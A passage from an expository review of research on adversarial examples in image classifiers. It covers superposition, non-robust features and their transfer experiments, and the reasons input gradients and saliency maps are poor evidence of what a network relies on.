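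Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look more robust.

They also intervened in the other direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the standard network had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. Many robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so how the features overlap seems to matter too.

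### Does superposition make real networks vulnerable?

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, so superposition can't be measured directly. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries at a time. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of dictionary entries per reconstruction, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, but the errors could also be smaller because robust networks discard fine detail and so have simpler activations to rebuild.

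Attacked pictures also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, an iterated attack raised the average number from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128.

These results show that making a real network robust changes a proxy for superposition. The explanation requires causation in the other direction, with reduced superposition making a real network more robust, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to test that.

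In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on a linear network that has to represent classes using fewer hidden dimensions than there are classes. In their synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. With two hidden dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% with four classes to 11.1% with eight. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

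Attacks matched the direction the team derived from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. A close match is to be expected in a linear network, where this direction is the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, which any good attack should follow.

That gradient can be largest for an input that is evidence for neither the original class nor the attack's target. For example, suppose three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71) in two hidden dimensions. An attack that moves the answer from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 in proportion to −1, +1 and −1.41. If class 3's direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the attack would not change its input.

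Shared overlaps could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Attacks transferred between synthetic networks only 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network arranged its classes differently. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks had to arrange their classes in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the output. They tested whether overlaps between the class directions predicted how attacks with a budget of 2/255 affected classes other than the original and the target.

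| Bottleneck width | Correlation, overlaps and side effects | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Narrow bottlenecks clearly changed the structure of the attacks but hardly changed accuracy under attack. Among pictures that the networks classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with the narrowest bottleneck and 15% with the widest. If superposition in this layer caused much of the vulnerability, the narrowest bottleneck should have had the lowest accuracy. The team cites the flat accuracy as evidence that vulnerability isn't just due to a lack of capacity. The result is also the closest thing to a test of whether superposition causes vulnerability, and it gives no evidence that it does. Earlier layers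 may still matter, since the experiment changed only the end of the network.

The explanations can lead to different views of weight decay. Melamed and colleagues recommend it because it removes leftover weights. Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay also reduced the effective dimensions of the network's representation from 29 to 6, and overlaps then predicted the attacks' side effects much better. They warn that regularisation may create vulnerability, although in this experiment they measured the structure of attacks, not robust accuracy.

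### Class regions that fill image space

Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the nearly full-dimensional regions that standard networks assign to each class. To sample a region, they begin with random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then combine the variances of the samples in each principal direction into a participation ratio:

(sum of variances)² / (sum of squared variances)

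The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in all directions. It is about 3,060 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, but only about 10 for real pictures of a class. Another method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for real pictures. CLIP's region for a string of random letters had more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, as many as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

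The team argues that such regions come close to every image simply because they extend in so many directions. They worked this out for a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces that difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the random image lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers a distance of about R.

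In a simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has a squared length of about 3, so even with full-dimensional ellipsoids, the toy model doesn't bring a class region within reach of a standard attack.

Among 18 CIFAR-10 models with different levels of robust accuracy, the more robust models had lower-dimensional regions, and these lay further from random images. The squared distance was around 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions and close to zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Even the most robust models had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, samples that began as noise ended up as recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

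The correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. No model was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training could change both properties at once. The sampling method also links the two measurements. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as confidence passes 90%. In a standard network this takes very little change, so the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction and therefore guarantees a high participation ratio. The high dimension is thus partly a result of the region being close to everything, rather than a separate reason for it.

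### Where should gradients be large?

Most of these explanations are compatible. Random initial weights make a network steep, and a lack of variation in the data lets some of that steepness survive. The result is a boundary that tilts towards the data, which also brings the regions of other classes close to every picture. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to lie off the manifold too, because natural pictures don't activate features in those combinations. But the explanations make different predictions about the gradient:

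| Explanation | Where gradients should be large |
|---|---|
| Leftover initial weights | In directions in which the training data don't vary, with a different pattern for each random start |
| Learned offsets | In directions in which pictures vary little but classes differ slightly, with similar patterns in different networks |
| Superposition | On inputs whose features overlap with the classes in question, even if those inputs are irrelevant to them |
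| Oversized class regions | Almost everywhere in image space, including around pure noise |

The evidence on real gradients fits the first two rows best but doesn't distinguish between them. Natural images have little fine detail compared with their broad patterns of light and dark, so a pattern that flips from one pixel to the next is a low-variance direction. This matches what Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found in networks that were not robust, where gradients flipped from pixel to pixel and were large in flat areas.

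Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is better explained by learned offsets or superposition than by leftover weights. Leftover weights have no effect on pictures that lie on the manifold, so a network can be very sensitive in those directions without relying on them. Learned offsets help to identify the class, so they would be an example of features that are predictive but too faint for people to notice.

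## Do the perturbations exploit features that the model really uses?

If ordinary training makes a network steep in directions that carry no information about the class, a large gradient is poor evidence that the network relies on a feature. But steep directions can also help predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks often work by changing real patterns in the data that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. Their experiments are the best evidence that a large gradient can correspond to a feature the model uses.

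### What is a non-robust feature?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its mean over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with E standing for the average over the data, the definitions are:

- **Useful feature:** E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. The feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
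- **Robust feature:** E[minimum of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero, where the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The feature still predicts the label after the worst perturbation.
- **Useful, non-robust feature:** E[y·f(x)] is above zero, but the worst-case average is below zero. The feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, and an attacker can make it predict the wrong one.

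Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, so nothing steers a network away from non-robust features.

The team also analysed a simple case that shows why a useful feature can be steep. Suppose each pixel independently follows a bell curve, with mean μ in one class, −μ in the other, and variance σ² in both. The best classifier then gives the pixel a weight proportional to μ/σ². A pixel with means of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets a weight of 5, while one with means of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005 gets 400.

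The second pixel should have the larger weight, because its class means are two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. On average it contributes 4 to the classifier's score (400 × 0.01), while the first pixel contributes 1. So the classifier does rely more on the pixel with the larger gradient, although the gradients differ by a factor of 80 and the contributions by only a factor of 4. The second pixel is also easy to attack, since a change of 0.02 turns a typical value for one class into a typical value for the other. In this model, adversarial training has an effect like adding variance to every pixel, which reduces the second pixel's weight most.

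### Training without non-robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5.
2. For each training picture x, they chose another training picture at random as a starting point.
3. They altered the starting picture over 1,000 gradient steps, until the activations in the robust network's last hidden layer were close to those for x.
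4. They gave the result the label of x, and trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way.

The starting picture is unrelated to the label, so any feature that the robust network does not use should no longer predict the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. The table gives accuracy on the original test pictures.

| Training pictures and method | Unaltered | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
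|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built with the robust network, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built with the standard network, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures made a network considerably more robust, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the new network was still much easier to fool than the adversarially trained one, and the gap was wider in later tests with L-infinity attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%.

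Crawford and colleagues found that non-robust features had come back. They suggest that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, so a new network can learn the non-robust parts from the cleaned pictures. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly hypothesised that a non-robust feature might detect a small part of something people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, nobody can cleanly remove one kind of feature and keep the other.

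### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment is more direct evidence about the perturbations themselves:

1. The team trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training picture a target class, either at random or by moving one place down the list of classes, so that every cat became "deer".
3. They perturbed the picture until the network gave the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 2.3 steps out of 255 per value.
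4. They replaced the correct label with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered test pictures with the correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of the test pictures correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed shift, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

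The test pictures had no perturbations. The new network could therefore do well only if the patterns it had learned from the perturbations also occur in ordinary pictures of the same classes. The tilted two-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why. Its lead for "cat" is (x₁ − 0.5) + 10(x₂ − 0.5), and the first pixel is 0.7 in cats and 0.3 in dogs. Consider two possible datasets:

- **Dataset A:** the second pixel is 0.5 in every picture.
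- **Dataset B:** the second pixel is 0.51 in every cat and 0.49 in every dog.

In both cases, we give each training picture a random label and set its second pixel to 0.53 if the label is "cat" or 0.47 if it is "dog". This is enough to make the tilted classifier agree with the label. The first pixel no longer predicts the label, so a new classifier has to learn from the second. The new classifier can only guess on unaltered pictures from dataset A, where the second pixel is always 0.5, but it gets every unaltered picture from dataset B right.

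The fixed shift is a stricter test than random targets, because the visible content consistently predicts the wrong class. A network that learned what people see in the pictures would label a real cat "deer". The new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted class for only 16.2%. When the team made the perturbations with a robust network, the result reversed, to 5.8% correct and 65.5% shifted. The invisible patterns therefore came from the standard network, and the new network learned them even though it could have used the visible content.

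### Could anything else explain the result?

Some of the accuracy with random targets comes from robust features. An attack can slightly strengthen a visible feature of the target class, such as an overall colour, and when the labels are otherwise random, a model can learn from even a faint trace of it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 23.5% after training on the random-target set, but 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed-shift set. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-shift set is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from the random-target set that non-robust features help classify clean pictures.

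Another possibility is that the new network copies the old one. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from unaltered pictures that are all mislabelled, and argued that the original experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the result also holds when the two networks have different designs, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. It can copy the first one's features, but this would help on new pictures only if those features were useful. That reply is convincing, and it's compatible with Gorton and Lewis's view that the perturbations encode useful features that interfere with one another.

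The result has also held up on other kinds of pictures. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five collections of small medical images, with a budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled pictures had 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. They didn't use a fixed shift, so robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

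Neither version of the experiment measures how much the first network's accuracy depends on non-robust features. Mouton and colleagues came closer by comparing standard networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, for example from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue slides. If the whole drop came from losing non-robust features, a modest part of standard networks' accuracy would depend on them. Adversarial training changes other things too, so this is only a rough estimate.

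### Adversarial examples that carry no class information

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the same networks also have adversarial examples of another kind. His idea was that the gradient has two parts, one that changes features of the target class and one that is specific to the attacked network and points off the data manifold. Ordinary attacks follow both. To follow only the second, he trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starts and looked for a perturbation that minimises

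loss(attacked network, target class) + average loss(the ten other networks, correct class)

The perturbation has to fool the attacked network while leaving the other ten correct. Changing a feature that all the networks use would raise the loss on the other ten, so the search avoids it. These attacks fooled the attacked network about 99% of the time. Nakkiran then measured how often they also fooled a newly trained network, and used them to repeat the fixed-shift experiment.

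| Attack on CIFAR-10 | New network gives the target class | Correct class after training on the attacks | Shifted class after training on the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels and learned almost nothing about the correct classes. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this in 2026. Networks trained on ordinary attacks reached 33.4% accuracy with the fixed shift and 62.0% with random targets, while those trained on attacks built like Nakkiran's reached 7.8% and 11.3%.

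Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the pictures have no fragile features. Every picture is nearly all black or nearly all white, on a scale from −1 to 1, with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell the two classes apart even when an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test picture. Fitting the wrong labels required the network's output to change steeply enough to separate pictures that differ only in their noise. After one pass through the data, before it had fitted those labels, the network was still robust.

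Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that fixing "bugs" in networks would therefore not remove the problem. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which supports the link between transfer and useful features. In their own experiments with five network designs, the designs that learned most from the mislabelled-looking pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

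Their claim that networks learn the non-robust features more readily than the visible ones has weaker support. It held in their own fixed-shift experiment, by 43.7% to 16.2%, but in Nakkiran's replication with ordinary L-infinity attacks, networks learned the visible features more readily, by 40.4% to 23.7%. How much a new network learns from the perturbations evidently depends on how the attack is run, though it is nearly always more than chance.

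### Which kind do ordinary attacks find?

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then gave the original and altered pictures to four copies trained from different random starts. They measured how far the copies' average output moved, as a fraction of the typical difference in output between clean pictures of the two classes. If it moved by less than 10%, the perturbation had hardly changed the features that the networks share. The table gives the share of successful attacks that fell below this 10% threshold. It also covers a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that still work well after a small worst-case change to them.

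| Budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: attacks that hardly affect the copies | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: attacks that hardly affect the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Perturbations of 8/255, which people often notice, nearly always changed shared features, but most successful attacks at 1/255, where the perturbations are hard to see, did not. The evidence that attacks use real features is therefore weakest for the least visible perturbations.

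But the measurement may overstate this difference. A tiny change to a shared feature can change one network's prediction if the input was already close to that network's decision boundary, while leaving four others almost as confident as before. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations also transferred poorly, but they transferred much better when amplified in the same direction.

The SAM results are better evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. Attacks that exploit a single network were less common with SAM, but changing the shared features still took an average L2 perturbation of 0.38, the same as in the standard network. Adversarial training raised that figure to 1.61.

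One perturbation can also contain both kinds of change. In *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and Lee (2022) computed perturbations for 200 ImageNet pictures on 270 different networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each picture, and averaged the results. Averaging should mostly cancel whatever is specific to one network and leave what the networks have in common.

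The averaged perturbations looked like faint negatives of the object in the picture. When the team inverted them and increased the contrast, twelve people chose the right class out of 20 with an average accuracy of 80.7%, excluding the highest and lowest scores. Another network, VGG16, correctly classified 56% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those made on a single network, about the rate expected from guessing. The averaged perturbations were also strong attacks, cutting the average accuracy of four networks outside the 270 from 81.8% to 13.2% with a change of 0.02 per value.

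So a single network's gradient can look like noise and still contain a recognisable trace of the object. This counts against the idea that all useful non-robust features are meaningless to people. But the noise added to each picture also smooths the gradient, so the improvement doesn't come only from combining networks.

### Do non-robust features help with other tasks?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a feature should count as truly useful only if it helps in several kinds of learning. They used Ilyas and colleagues' first procedure to build one CIFAR-10 training set from a robust network and another from a standard network. They then trained networks on each set in four ways:

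- predicting the label, as usual
- matching differently cropped and coloured versions of the same picture (contrastive learning)
- filling in hidden parts of a picture
- removing noise from a picture, as diffusion models do

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures. In the worst of the four cases, this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features worked well only for networks that learned from labels. Similarly, attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks that learned in different ways. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of learning.

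This is a good reason not to treat non-robust features as general facts about what is in a picture. It is a much weaker reason to think that a classifier doesn't rely on them, because a classifier can rely on a shortcut. The test can also miss faint patterns, because a network that fills in hidden patches has to reproduce the visible content but can ignore a pattern that hardly changes any pixel. The network's representation might then lack the pattern, even if the pattern predicts the label perfectly.

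### Why the gradient can't tell the two apart

For a linear feature, the size of the gradient and the usefulness of the feature are separate quantities. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the worst-case average in Ilyas and colleagues' definition is then

usefulness − ε × (dual norm of the feature's gradient)

The gradient determines how much an attacker can take away. It says nothing about how much was there to begin with.

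We can apply this definition to the tilted classifier's lead, scaled to have a variance of 1. Its usefulness is 1 in both datasets, since it always has the right sign. With an L-infinity budget of 0.04, the worst-case average is −1.2 in dataset A and −0.47 in dataset B, so the lead is a useful, non-robust feature in both. But in dataset A, all of the usefulness comes from the first pixel, and the second only makes the lead steeper. Goh identified this kind of mixture as a flaw in the definition.

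Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that mixtures can't explain the result of the fixed-shift experiment. In dataset A, the attack would change only the useless pixel, so a new classifier would learn to associate the first pixel with the wrong class and would fail on clean pictures.

The distinction is between "sensitivity" and "reliance". In dataset A, the classifier is sensitive to the second pixel but doesn't rely on it, because the pixel never varies. In dataset B, the second pixel supplies a third of the classifier's lead on every ordinary picture. The gradient of the lead is (1, 10) in both datasets, so a saliency map would mark the second pixel as ten times as important as the first, even in dataset A, where it carries no information.

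Telling the datasets apart requires information that the gradient doesn't contain, such as how the second pixel varies across real pictures. For deep networks, researchers got that information by training additional networks and testing them on clean pictures. Because those experiments test a whole set of perturbations at once, they can show that a network's steep directions include useful features, but not which bright pixels in a particular saliency map belong to those features.

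## Why is a large gradient not by itself evidence of reliance?

A saliency map does not reliably show which pixels a model uses, because the gradient can be large at a pixel the model does not rely on and small at one it does. Two very small models are enough to show both cases. They contradict the view in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), which trained models by constraining their gradients and called input gradients "necessarily faithful to the model".

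### A large gradient without reliance

The tilted classifier was sensitive to a pixel that never varied in dataset A. A starker example is a model with two inputs that answers "yes" when its output is positive and "no" when it is negative:

f = x₁ + 100x₂

Suppose that x₁ varies from picture to picture, while x₂ is 0 in all real data, like the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. The gradient is (1, 100), so a saliency map would show x₂ as a hundred times as important as x₁. Yet deleting x₂ from the model would not change its output on any real input.

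An attacker can still use the large gradient. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1. Lowering x₂ to −0.02 changes the output to −1, which flips the answer.

### Reliance with almost no gradient

Now take a model with a single input:

f = tanh(10x₁)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The output is almost exactly 1 at x₁ = 1 and almost exactly −1 at x₁ = −1. The gradient at both inputs is only about 0.00000008, even though the output depends only on x₁.

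This is saturation, as in the classifier whose loss gradient vanished because it was so confident. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. As a remedy, the paper proposes integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path of inputs. *Right for the Right Reasons* also acknowledges that gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary.

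Saturation can make unimportant features look important too, because saliency maps show relative sizes. Suppose we add a second input to the tanh model:

f = tanh(10x₁) + 0.001x₂

If x₂ is random noise between −1 and 1, it can change the answer only when x₁ is within about 0.0001 of zero. But at x₁ = 1, the gradient for x₂ is about 12,000 times as large as the gradient for x₁. On a gradient map scaled to its brightest pixel, x₂ would look white and x₁ black.

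### Doesn't the first model rely on x₂ staying at 0?

One could object that x₁ + 100x₂ does rely on x₂, since it gives wrong answers as soon as x₂ moves. Whether that is right depends on which of two questions we are asking:

- **Dependence under any possible change:** would the output change if someone set x₂ to a different value, including values that never occur? This matters for attacks, faulty sensors and new kinds of data.
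- **Dependence on the inputs that occur:** do the values that x₂ takes in real data help to produce the model's answers? This matters for explaining how the model gets real pictures right, and it is what "reliance" means here.

The objection is correct on the first question. A camera with a slightly bright pixel in the wrong place would break the model, and the gradient is evidence of that weakness. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) defines a model's dependence on a feature roughly this way, as the model's behaviour when the feature varies within a set distance of its current value. But the second question can't be answered from the gradient, as the tilted classifier's two datasets showed.

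Despite the objection, the inference still fails in the tanh example. Moving x₁ from 1 to −1 reverses the output, so the model depends on x₁ in both senses. The gradient doesn't show this dependence because it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, drew a related distinction for Shapley values, a method that divides a model's output for one input among its features. The method reveals the features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages over every possible order. Features not yet revealed need stand-in values, and there are two ways to choose them:

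- If the stand-ins ignore what the method has already revealed, the result is "true to the model". Only features that the model reads can receive credit.
- If the stand-ins have to fit the revealed features, the result is "true to the data". A feature can then receive credit merely because it is correlated with others. In one model of five-year mortality, body mass index received credit although the model did not include it.

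The ranking that was true to the model and the ranking that was true to the data did better on different tasks. For a model of loan defaults, the team set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, which lowered the predicted risk far more when the ranking was true to the model. In a simulation with real gene measurements, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and the ranking that was true to the data found more of the 40.

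Neither version agrees with the gradient about x₂. In a linear model, the version that is true to the model credits a feature with its weight times its distance from its average, which for x₂ is 100 × 0. Although this version is designed to describe the model rather than the data, it gives x₂ no credit because it uses only values that x₂ takes in real data.

Chen and colleagues think being true to the model is best for most explanations. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) disputes this because real features are often highly correlated and people often can't change one at a time. Both choices have drawbacks. According to *ExplainerPFN* (2026), ignoring correlations means testing the model on combinations of features that never occur, while respecting them means estimating how the features vary together, and any errors in that estimate carry over to the explanation.

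### Adding the same function to every logit

Gradients of logits have a further weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that a network's logit gradients can change arbitrarily without any change in its probabilities. The proof takes one line. Let f₁ to f_C be the logits for C classes, and add the same function h(x) to all of them. The probability of class i becomes

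e^(fᵢ + h) / (e^(f₁ + h) + … + e^(f_C + h)) = (e^h × e^fᵢ) / (e^h × (e^f₁ + … + e^f_C)) = e^fᵢ / (e^f₁ + … + e^f_C)

The factor e^h cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every picture. But the gradient of logit i is now the old gradient plus the gradient of h. Since h can be any function, we can choose it to give one class's logit any gradient we like at a given picture.

In the toy cat and dog classifier, the logits are 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂. Adding −3x₁ + 10x₂ to both gives

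- cat logit = 11x₂
- dog logit = −2x₁ + 12x₂

The gradient of the cat logit has changed from (3, 1) to (0, 11), so the first pixel no longer appears on the map. But the cat's lead is still 2x₁ − x₂, which weights the first pixel twice as heavily as the second.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) altered VGG19, a standard ImageNet network, by adding ten times the sum of the activations in the top left corner of the final pooling layer to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, which makes a coarser map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layers instead of at the pixels. In their examples, which included a football and a dog, maps made from the altered logits highlighted the top left corner of the picture, while maps made from the probabilities did not change. The alteration required no training, and further training would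 not undo it, because the loss doesn't depend on the added function. These few examples show that the alteration works, but not that ordinary networks have misleading logit gradients of this kind.

The proof doesn't apply to loss gradients, because adding h to every logit doesn't change them. The loss gradient for class i is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients minus the logit gradient for class i. Adding h adds ∇h to both the average and the gradient subtracted from it, so the two cancel. In the altered toy classifier, the loss gradient at (0.6, 0.4) is still (−0.62, 0.31). The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't change either.

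Loss gradients aren't good evidence of reliance. If one class leads another by x₁ + 100x₂, the loss gradient is also a hundred times as large for x₂ as for x₁.

Srinivas and Fleuret separately showed that two models can have almost the same loss everywhere but very different gradients. Adding a ripple of the form ε sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε, but can change its derivative by as much as εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the derivative for a pixel can change by 1,000. Such a ripple would repeat more than 600 times within a single step of the 0-to-255 scale. The argument is not evidence that trained networks contain ripples like these.

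### Do logit gradients describe the data instead?

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that maps made from them often show recognisable objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that a classifier contains an implicit density model, which assigns each picture a probability density, a measure of how common such pictures are. They define the density of picture x together with class i as e^fᵢ(x)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives back the softmax probabilities. Taking logarithms gives

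fᵢ(x) = log p(class i given x) + log p(x) + constant

The logit for class i is the sum of two terms. The first is minus the loss for class i, and the second describes how common the picture is, whatever its class. The logit's gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients of both terms. Adding the same h to every logit changes only the second term.

For the toy classifier at (0.6, 0.4), the gradient of the cat logit splits like this:

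(3, 1) = (0.62, −0.31) + (2.38, 1.31)

Only the first part relates to telling cats from dogs. The second part is much larger and points towards pictures to which the implicit model assigns a higher probability.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that maps look meaningful when the implicit density is close to the real distribution of pictures. They tested this by training an 18-layer ResNet in four ways on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Score-matching brings the slopes of the implicit density closer to those of the data distribution. In practice, it trains the network so that each real picture lies near a peak of the density, where the slope is small and the surface curves downwards. Anti-score-matching pushes the curvature the other way. Another of the four methods penalized the network's gradient norm.

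The team examined the density each network had learned by starting from random inputs and using gradient ascent to increase the logit. They then tested whether an independently trained network could recognise the resulting pictures.

| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | Generated pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
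| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

They then tested the maps by setting the pixels with the smallest gradients to the picture's mean value and measuring accuracy, which should stay high if those pixels are unimportant. Accuracy fell least with score-matching and the gradient penalty, and most with anti-score-matching. Since some networks might tolerate replaced pixels better than others, they also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own map did.

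That last result makes it harder to infer reliance from a gradient. If a network's gradient were the best guide to what it relies on, another network's gradient should not be a better guide.

The density explanation has weaker support. Score-matching includes a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, and that penalty alone produced the most recognisable pictures. Smoother gradients might therefore explain the improvement without reference to density. The ordinary network also gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones, so its implicit model was a poor match for the data. The team left open why ordinary training should produce any match at all.

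Srinivas later revised the explanation with Bordt and Lakkaraju in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They argue that the relevant part of the data is the part that carries information about the class, such as the bird and not the branch behind it. They proved that the off-manifold share of a gradient's squared length equals the share of the model's response to tiny random noise that comes from off-manifold changes. A map can therefore stay close to the manifold only if the model responds little to off-manifold changes. This was true of the robust models they tested, including those trained with a gradient penalty.

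They also point out that even the best possible classifier is undefined off the manifold, because no class has any images there. They had to add noise to the data to give the classifier a gradient in directions that leave the manifold. So in most directions of image space, the data don't determine the correct gradient.

### Models that agree on every real input

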